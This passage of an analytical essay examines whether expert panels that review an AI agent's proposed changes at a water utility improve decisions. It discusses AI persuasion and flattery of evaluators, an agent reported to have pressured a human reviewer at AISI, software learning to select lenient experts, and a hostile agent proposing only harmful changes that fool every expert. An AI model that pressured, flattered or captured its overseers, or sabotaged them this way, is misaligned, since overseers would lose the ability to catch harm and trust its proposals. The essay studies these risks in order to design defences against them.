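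The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to replies of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. The water company should therefore limit the agent to one short statement in the second round and not let it chat with the experts. A short statement can still persuade, since the limited model did as well as the coached debaters.

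Most of the effect had faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later, but the company's panel decides within an hour.

If experts find out when an adviser was wrong, they can learn that it is unreliable and protect themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. A model that was always wrong persuaded people 21% of the time if they saw the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they didn't. Without that feedback, a model that was always right was no more persuasive.

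Feedback would help the company's experts less than it helped these participants. If 2% of changes are harmful, an agent that calls every change safe is right 98% of the time, so its record would look excellent. The experts would also get no feedback on refused changes.

There is also some evidence that models tell evaluators what they want to hear. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 management consultants questioned GPT-4's answers to a business problem. The model first added statistics, then apologised and praised the consultants, but kept defending its original conclusion. Walsh describes the model's tactics but not how often they worked, and GPT-4 is an old model. Still, the study is a good reason not to have experts test a proposal by arguing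 with the agent that made it.

Developers can make models more persuasive through training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that such training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and made the models' claims less accurate. An agent that is rewarded whenever a panel approves its proposal may learn to persuade in much the same way, even if nobody intends it. In 2026 an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put pressure on a human reviewer, who refused to approve its work, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

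### Software that learns to ask lenient experts

An AI system can also capture a panel by choosing its members, without persuading anyone. Suppose the company lets software choose the experts and rewards the software for each task the agent finishes. When an expert refuses approval, the task stays unfinished, so the software learns to choose experts who approve.

The figures below use the earlier assumptions about majority votes by three experts, at a 2% risk of harm. Suppose some experts are lenient. They recognise only 60% of the harmful changes that don't fool everyone, instead of 85%, and object to 4% of changes that look safe, instead of 13.5%.

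| | Three ordinary experts | Three lenient experts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 93.5% | 98.4% |
| Good changes refused | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harmful changes stopped | 81% | 55% |
| Average result per consultation | $6,200 | $4,600 |

If the software moved all 200 monthly consultations to lenient experts, it would record about ten more finished tasks a month, nine of them good changes and one harmful. The company would lose about $320,000 a month even though its completion rate would improve.

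Adding accuracy to the reward may not solve this, because approval is much quicker to measure. A lenient expert approves 95% of proposals and an ordinary one 85%, so at 15 answers a month each, six months is nearly always enough to tell which is which. Harmful changes are so rare that the software would learn which experts tend to approve long before it learned which are accurate. Limits on asking a second panel don't help either, because the first panel already approves.

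This is an argument about incentives, not a report of something that has happened. It applies equally to a manager whose bonus depends on finished work.

To detect the problem, the company can draw the panel by lottery for a random half of its consultations and let the software choose it for the other half. The two halves should then contain similar proposals, so a large difference in approval rates must come from who was asked. In the example, the company would need about 250 consultations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the panels' decisions. If it compared the experts' individual answers instead, it would need only about 55 of each kind, or just over two weeks of consultations. Real proposals vary more than those in the example, so the company should plan for a longer test.

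A higher approval rate under chosen assignment doesn't prove capture, because the software may have found experts who raise fewer false alarms. The company should also compare how many planted harmful cases each kind of panel stops. It can then check whether individual experts approve more often when the software chooses them than when they are drawn by lottery, as the Gujarat auditors did when the plants hired them. The cases they review under the two methods must be equally difficult, since the software may send each expert the cases they are most likely to approve.

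### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence against capture is to have an outside body appoint the experts. A regulator or professional body could choose the roster for several water companies, and separate software could draw each panel by lottery from the experts qualified to judge the case. If the outside body charged 10% of the experts' fees, the company would pay $12,000 a month. The larger risk is that a body that is blamed for accidents but gains nothing from good changes will appoint overly cautious people. If panels refused 10% of good changes instead of 5%, the company would lose another $98,000 a month.

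Fixed terms protect experts from dismissal for an unwelcome answer, and rotation limits familiarity. FDA committee members serve for up to four years, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. With four-year terms, the water company would replace ten of its 40 experts a year. Testing the ten newcomers on 15 questions each would cost $30,000 a year, and the company would lose the long records it needs to correct experts' biases. The terms should not be renewable, because an expert who hopes for a second term still has a reason to please the managers. Rotation alone is weak protection, since Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and false reports were still common.

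Experts' pay should not depend on the answer, the number of approvals or whether the agent finishes its task. A flat fee from a fund that the managers don't control meets this condition, but gives experts little reason to work hard. The company could copy the surprise checks in Gujarat by sending a random 20% of decided cases to a second panel, which would cost $24,000 a month in fees. It could also bar experts from working for the developer for a year after they leave the roster. Some good candidates would then decline to join or ask for higher fees.

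Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, but it doesn't remove the conflict. After the FDA tightened its disclosure rules in 2002, advisory committee members gave much more detailed statements, but they reported conflicts and stood aside about as often as before. Disclosure is more useful if somebody acts on it, for example by excluding anyone who advises only the agent's developer. The rule for acting on disclosures should be public. GAO found that the FDA withdrew its guidance on judging members' financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

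An independent case file reduces the agent's control over what experts know, as long as the agent doesn't choose the measurements either. The panel should be able to order its own samples, and routine samples should come from randomly selected hydrants. This makes more work for crews and sometimes causes delays. For conversations, *LLM Wardens* (2026) also proposes using a separate AI model to watch for attempts to manipulate the user. The company would have to make sure that this model doesn't come from the agent's developer.

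It could also pay a fourth expert $40,000 a month to make the best case against each proposal. The role should rotate, because colleagues will soon discount someone who always objects. The dissenter shouldn't vote. If one of the three votes were always an objection, one more would stop a change, and the panel would refuse 25% of good changes instead of 5%.

### When the best-informed experts have ties

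Strict rules on independence may exclude the people who know most. The technician who understands a district's pipes probably works for the water company, and the engineers who understand the agent may have worked for its developer. McComas et al. (*Conflicted scientists*, 2005) surveyed 92 members of FDA committees, many of whom seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest. Cooper and Golec found that after a law effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. If conflicts of interest were the main cause of lenient votes, one would expect votes for approval to fall.

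A serious objection to banning every tie is that it could exclude experts who are needed. The FDA can admit a member with a conflict when it needs their expertise enough. In January 2025, for example, it let a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms take part in a meeting about an injection for leg pain.

An expert with close ties can still inform a panel without voting on it. The technician can describe the pipes and answer questions in writing, stating the tie at the top, while three people without close ties give the probabilities. The panel should also ask someone independent about the same facts, because testimony can be one-sided, as it was among the FDA's public speakers. If no independent chemist is available, the company could seat one who has worked for several competing developers, because the FDA members with ties on both sides showed no clear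 bias.

Greater knowledge also makes up for only a small bias. Suppose an expert with ties would recognise 95% of the detectable dangers and an independent colleague 85%. If the ties suppress more than about one in ten of the first expert's objections, the independent colleague becomes the better choice for catching harm.

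## Testing whether consultation improves decisions

Independent, honest experts may still be right less often than the agent. If so, a panel with the power to stop the agent could replace good decisions with worse ones, and the water company would pay $600 in fees each time.

### Systems that beat their experts

The clearest example so far is medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported that the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, while general physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the 304 cases came from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians without reference materials scored only 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

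As in a real examination, the system being tested has to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and it revises its working diagnosis as results arrive. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that it does this by coordinating a simulated panel of clinical experts, so it may already have some of the variety that a human panel would add. An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reports that this method raised the accuracy of models from several developers by an average of 11 percentage points.

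The physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would send such cases to specialists. A well-chosen panel could therefore do better than 36%. But generalists do see ordinary emergency cases, and the system also led by 33 points on those. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%. Gustavo Carneiro, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the task in that study was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. An autonomous system also seeks a second opinion at a consultation point, so the result is relevant here.

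### When weaker experts still help

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and each expert is right 75% of the time. A majority of three such experts is right 84% of the time, so the experts are worse than the AI even as a group. They can still improve its decisions if each vote has the right weight.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the best rule for independent judges, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. If judge *i* is right with probability *aᵢ*, that judge's vote has a weight of

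*wᵢ* = ln(*aᵢ* / (1 − *aᵢ*)),

and the answer with the larger total weight wins. The weight is the log-odds that the judge is right. If both answers are equally likely at the start, a vote from a judge who is right 75% of the time makes an answer three times as likely as its alternative. Each further independent vote multiplies the odds again, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition.

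The AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1, which gives it a weight of 2.20. Each expert's odds are 3 to 1, which gives a weight of 1.10, exactly half the AI's. The table shows how often the AI and a unanimous group of experts would disagree, and which side would be right.

| Experts asked | AI right, all experts wrong | AI wrong, all experts right | Whom to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.5% | 7.5% | The AI |
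| Two | 5.6% | 5.6% | Either |
| Three | 1.4% | 4.2% | The experts |

One expert should therefore never overturn the AI, two who agree carry the same weight as the AI, and three who agree should overturn it. If the AI is overturned only when all three experts disagree with it, accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8%. If two of the three could overturn it, accuracy would fall to 84%, because the AI's answer would no longer affect the decision.

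All this assumes that the experts and the AI make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that the experts tend to fail on the same cases as the AI. Each expert is still right 75% of the time overall, but less often when the AI is wrong and more often when it is right. Within each group of cases, the experts' errors are independent of one another.

| Expert's accuracy when the AI is wrong | Expert's accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy if three unanimous experts overturn the AI |
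|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 92.8% |
| 60% | 77% | 91.0% |
| 45% | 78% | 90.0% |
| 0% | 83% | 89.6% |

The gain disappears when the experts are right on about 45% of the AI's mistakes, an error correlation of only about 0.23 between the AI and each expert. Experts who are wrong whenever the AI is wrong can never correct it, and they occasionally overturn a right answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* reports a similar result for having a second person settle disagreements between a person and an AI. The AI does best alone if it is better than the people and everyone makes nearly the same decisions.

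Experts who are much less accurate than an AI can still help it when a question has many possible answers, because people who are wrong seldom give the same wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right on 83% of cases and two physicians are each right on 36%, as in Microsoft's study, and that their errors are independent. If both physicians separately name the same diagnosis and the AI names another, the physicians are more likely to be right, as long as two mistaken physicians pick the same wrong diagnosis less than about 6.5% of the time. In practice, the cases that the AI gets wrong are probably hard for physicians too, so the real limit would be lower.

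### Why a less accurate decision can be better

Accuracy is a misleading measure at the water company. If 2% of the changes that the agent sends to experts are harmful, the agent is right 98% of the time without the panel. The panel stops 80% of the harmful changes but also refuses 5% of the good ones, so with the panel only 94.7% of decisions are right, and about three in four refusals are wrong.

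The consultation is still worth $4,310 more per change than letting the agent act alone, because a harmful change costs 40 times what a good one brings in. At this level of risk, a panel that refuses 5% of good changes pays for itself if it stops at least 26% of the harmful ones. The experts can therefore be useful even if they are far less accurate than the agent, as long as they recognise some of the dangers it misses. The objection succeeds if the agent improves so much that fewer than about 0.66% of its proposals are harmful, or if the panel catches almost none of the remaining harm.

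### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed differences in performance as numbers of standard deviations to compare studies of very different tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

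The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

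These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. The agents will keep updating the analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI alone. In an exploratory analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

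This is strong evidence against assuming that a human check improves an AI's decisions, but weaker evidence against a well-designed panel. In more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Under the log-odds rule, one weaker person should not have that power. The studies also scored performance on each task, and few tasks involve errors that differ in severity as much as the water company's do.

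Results look better when a formula combines separate answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models, then combined the lists:

1. Software converted each diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that different names for the same disease counted as one answer.
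2. Each diagnosis earned points according to its rank. A second-placed diagnosis earned half as much as a first-placed one, and a third-placed diagnosis a third.
3. The researchers multiplied the points by a weight for the source's accuracy, which they had estimated on a separate fifth of the cases. Each model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one because many had judged only a few cases.
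4. The diagnoses with the most points formed the group's list.

Groups of physicians and models did better than physicians alone or models alone. The five models combined outperformed 85% of the individual physicians, but adding physicians still improved the result. Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34–54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30–38% of those. That rate is lower than the physicians' 51% across all cases, but high enough for them to help when a model missed the diagnosis.

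The models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones miss far fewer diagnoses. Physicians may also miss the diagnoses that current models still miss. A company therefore can't rely on the study for the size of the gain, but it can use the same method to measure how often its own experts recognise the agent's mistakes.

### Does a panel make a bad system acceptable?

A panel can do damage even if it never changes a decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people don't reliably prevent the harms that algorithms cause, so rules requiring oversight create a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, then avoid responsibility when the check fails. The Robodebt scheme, in which staff passed on debt notices without reading them, fits this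 description.

The water company could make the same mistake. If 5% of its agent's proposals are harmful, the agent loses an average of $10,500 per change without the panel and gains $3,425 with it, assuming the panel stops 80% of harmful changes. If the panel actually stops only 20%, each proposal loses an average of $8,575, and the company would have approved the agent only because it overestimated the panel. The panel would have to stop at least 63% of harmful changes for the agent to be better than no agent.

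One reply to Green is that some compulsory checks work. Mandatory second opinions slightly reduced caesareans in Latin America, and auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully under better rules. Neither case involved people checking an algorithm, but both suggest that the design of a check matters. Green's argument is strongest against untested oversight. The company can answer much of that argument by showing that the panel catches enough harm before relying on the panel, and by holding managers responsible for the outcome whatever the experts said.

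Testing doesn't answer the whole objection. If the company has told the agent to save energy at the expense of pressure in one poor district, experts who judge one flow reversal at a time may never get to question that goal. A panel that reviews individual decisions can't decide whether the system should exist in its present form, so somebody else has to.

### Reasons to consult that don't depend on accuracy

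Even an agent that forecasts better than every expert has no authority to change the managers' limit on risk, because that limit is a value judgment. When a decision involves a conflict of values that the limit doesn't cover, the decision should go to people who can be held accountable for it.

Consultation can also improve accountability. Residents who lose their water are entitled to an explanation from somebody who had the power to prevent the loss. A panel helps if its records show what the experts knew and why they agreed. It weakens accountability if the managers blame the panel, the experts blame the case file and the developer says people approved everything.

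The last reason is that an agent could be wrong on purpose, either because someone has tampered with it or because its training gave it goals that conflict with the company's. The log-odds rule would then be dangerous, because it gives a large weight to an agent that is right 98% of the time, and that record doesn't predict how the agent will act in the few cases it has chosen to sabotage. Experts who are less accurate on average can still protect the company if they have their own information and the agent can't outvote them.

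Protecting against deliberate harm is harder than protecting against mistakes. In the earlier example, 15% of harmful changes fool every expert. An agent that makes honest mistakes will propose such changes only some of the time, but a hostile agent could propose only those, and the panel would then stop none of its harmful changes instead of 80%. A company that wants protection against hostile agents has to test its panel with proposals designed to get past it.

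### Setting a baseline

To learn whether consultation helps, the company should compare four arrangements on the same past situations: the agent alone, the experts alone, the agent with its panel, and the agent with an automatic check by a second AI model. The automatic check is a serious alternative to the panel, since Anthropic's automated check refused far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. If the company compared only the agent with and without its panel, it could miss that the automatic check would do better for much less money.

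Old records show only the results of what operators did. If the agent proposes something else, nobody knows how it would have turned out. The company can estimate those outcomes with its hydraulic model, or ask engineers outside the roster to judge them without knowing who made the proposal. It should also test the agent on situations more recent than its training data, so the agent can't have learned the answers.

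### Planted cases

A planted case is a test case with a known right answer, mixed in with real consultations. Airports similarly use software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The water company could take a past change that discoloured the water, alter the names and places, and send it to a panel as a new proposal. The valve controller has to block every planted proposal, even if the panel approves it.

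If a panel misses a share *m* of harmful changes, it has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n* planted ones. The following numbers of planted changes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

| True share missed | Planted cases needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Conversely, a panel that catches 59 out of 59 planted cases probably misses less than 5% of such harm. But the company already expects its panels to miss 20%, so it mainly needs to know whether they are getting worse. It needs about 120 planted cases to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 20% to 30%, but only about 35 for a rise to 40%. At 20 planted cases a month, which would cost $12,000 in fees, the smaller rise would take six months to detect and the larger less than two.

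Planting twenty cases would also raise the share of harmful proposals from 2% to about 11% of consultations. This may keep experts alert, which is useful, but the results would then hold only while the planting continues. Experts may also refuse more good changes because they expect more harmful ones. The company should watch the refusal rate for real proposals when the planting starts, and ask experts to estimate the risk as if every case were real.

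The planted cases should cover each type of danger and match real ones in format, length and timing. Some should contain a misleading reading or leave out a recent repair, to see whether experts ask for what is missing. People who know the panel's habits should write others designed to win its approval. Once the answers are locked, the software should reveal that the case was planted and give the right answer, because experts rarely get such quick feedback on real harm. The company should not plant cases during a storm or other emergency, when an expert might dismiss a real danger as a test.

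Testers can also plant cases before the trigger, because testing the panel alone would miss the harmful changes that the trigger fails to refer. If the trigger refers 90% of harmful changes to the expert panel and the panel stops 80% of those, the whole arrangement stops only 72%.

### Assigning decisions at random

Planted cases show what experts notice, but not whether consultation improves results in the network. A randomised trial can show this, as the Swedish mammography trial did for its trigger. The company would randomly choose which decisions go to a panel and which the agent makes alone.

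Such a trial is expensive for risky decisions. If 2% of proposals are harmful and the panel stops 80% of those, the rate of harm should fall from 2% to 0.4%. The company would need about 720 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Leaving 720 changes unchecked would cost about $3.1 million more than consulting on them, and could harm people who never agreed to take part.

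Near the trigger's threshold of 0.66%, consulting and acting alone have about the same expected result, so choosing between them by lottery loses almost nothing on average. But harm is so rare at that level that each group in the trial would need about 2,200 decisions. The company should restrict such trials to changes that it can quickly reverse and whose worst result it can accept.

Comparing two kinds of panel is safer, since every decision still goes to experts. With 80 planted cases of each kind, the company could tell a panel that stops 80% of harmful changes from one that stops 60%. It would need nearly 3,000 of each to detect the expected difference between panels of three and five experts. It will have to settle small design choices by calculation and other people's research.

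The lottery should assign decisions separately within each type, so that one group doesn't end up with all the storm-day changes. The analyst should count every decision in the group that the lottery chose for it. A decision assigned to consultation stays in that group even if experts answer too late and a manager decides instead. Leaving it out would make consultation look better than it is, because late answers are one of its drawbacks.

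### What to measure

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports how often AI help corrected physicians' wrong diagnoses and how often it overturned right ones. The company can use the same two measures when its panel reviews the AI's proposals, recording how often the panel stops harmful ones and how often it refuses good ones. It also has to count delay and fees.

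Suppose the company holds 600 real consultations in one quarter, and panels refuse 45 of the proposed changes. The panels also receive 60 planted harmful cases and miss 15, so they seem to stop about 75% of harmful changes. Based on old records, an estimated 2% of proposals are harmful, or 12 of the 600. The panels therefore probably stopped nine harmful changes and wrongly refused 36 harmless ones.

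| Effect of consultation in the quarter | Amount | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes stopped | 9 | $3,600,000 |
| Good changes refused | 36 | −$360,000 |
| Delay | 600 consultations | −$600,000 |
| Fees, including planted cases | 660 panels | −$396,000 |
| Net gain | | $2,244,000 |

With only 60 planted cases, the true share stopped could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%, which puts the net gain between $1.7 million and $2.8 million. The net gain depends even more on the share of proposals that are harmful, and falls to about $400,000 if that share is 1% rather than 2%. The company can check the 2% figure by counting how many of the changes that went ahead did harm. If panels miss 25% of the 12 harmful changes expected in a quarter, the count should be about three. That is too few to confirm or rule out the 2% figure, but two years of counts should give a much better estimate.

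The operator should repeat the measurements whenever it installs a new version of the agent, because a better agent makes fewer harmful proposals and may make mistakes that are harder to see.

### Warning signs

Some signs of trouble appear in the records long before the company has enough planted cases to measure a decline, though most of them could also have harmless causes.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
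|---|---|---|
| Approval close to 100% | The agent makes better proposals | See whether panels still stop planted cases |
| Answers faster than anyone could read the file | The danger or safety is obvious | Compare accuracy on planted cases for fast and slow answers |
| Many risk estimates just below the managers' limit | Many proposals really are borderline | Change the limit without telling the experts and see whether the estimates move |
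| Reasons that repeat the case file or a colleague's words | The file contains the main argument | Ask the expert by phone to explain the answer |
| Experts never ask for a sample or missing fact | The files are complete | Leave an important fact out of a planted case |
| More refusals early in a shift than late | Riskier proposals arrive early | Spread planted cases evenly over the shift |
| Managers or the agent often get round a refusal | New information arrived | Read the recorded reasons and compare the outcomes |

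The company can work out in advance what counts as unusual. With an ordinary panel of three, about 13 of the 200 monthly proposals should end in refusal. Four or fewer refusals in a month would happen by chance less than once in 20 years, so a single month with a 98% approval rate is enough reason to investigate. A 1,500-word file takes about six minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A single two-minute answer means little, but an expert who usually answers that quickly is either guessing or suffering from approval fatigue.

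Managers should decide before the first test which results would make them change or end the consultations. For changes with a 2% risk, they could stop asking a panel that catches less than 26% of the harm, because such a panel costs more than it saves. They would then have to find better experts, use an automatic check that passes the same test, or stop the agent from making such changes. Letting the agent continue without a replacement for the panel would be reasonable only if the tests showed that the agent was safe enough alone.
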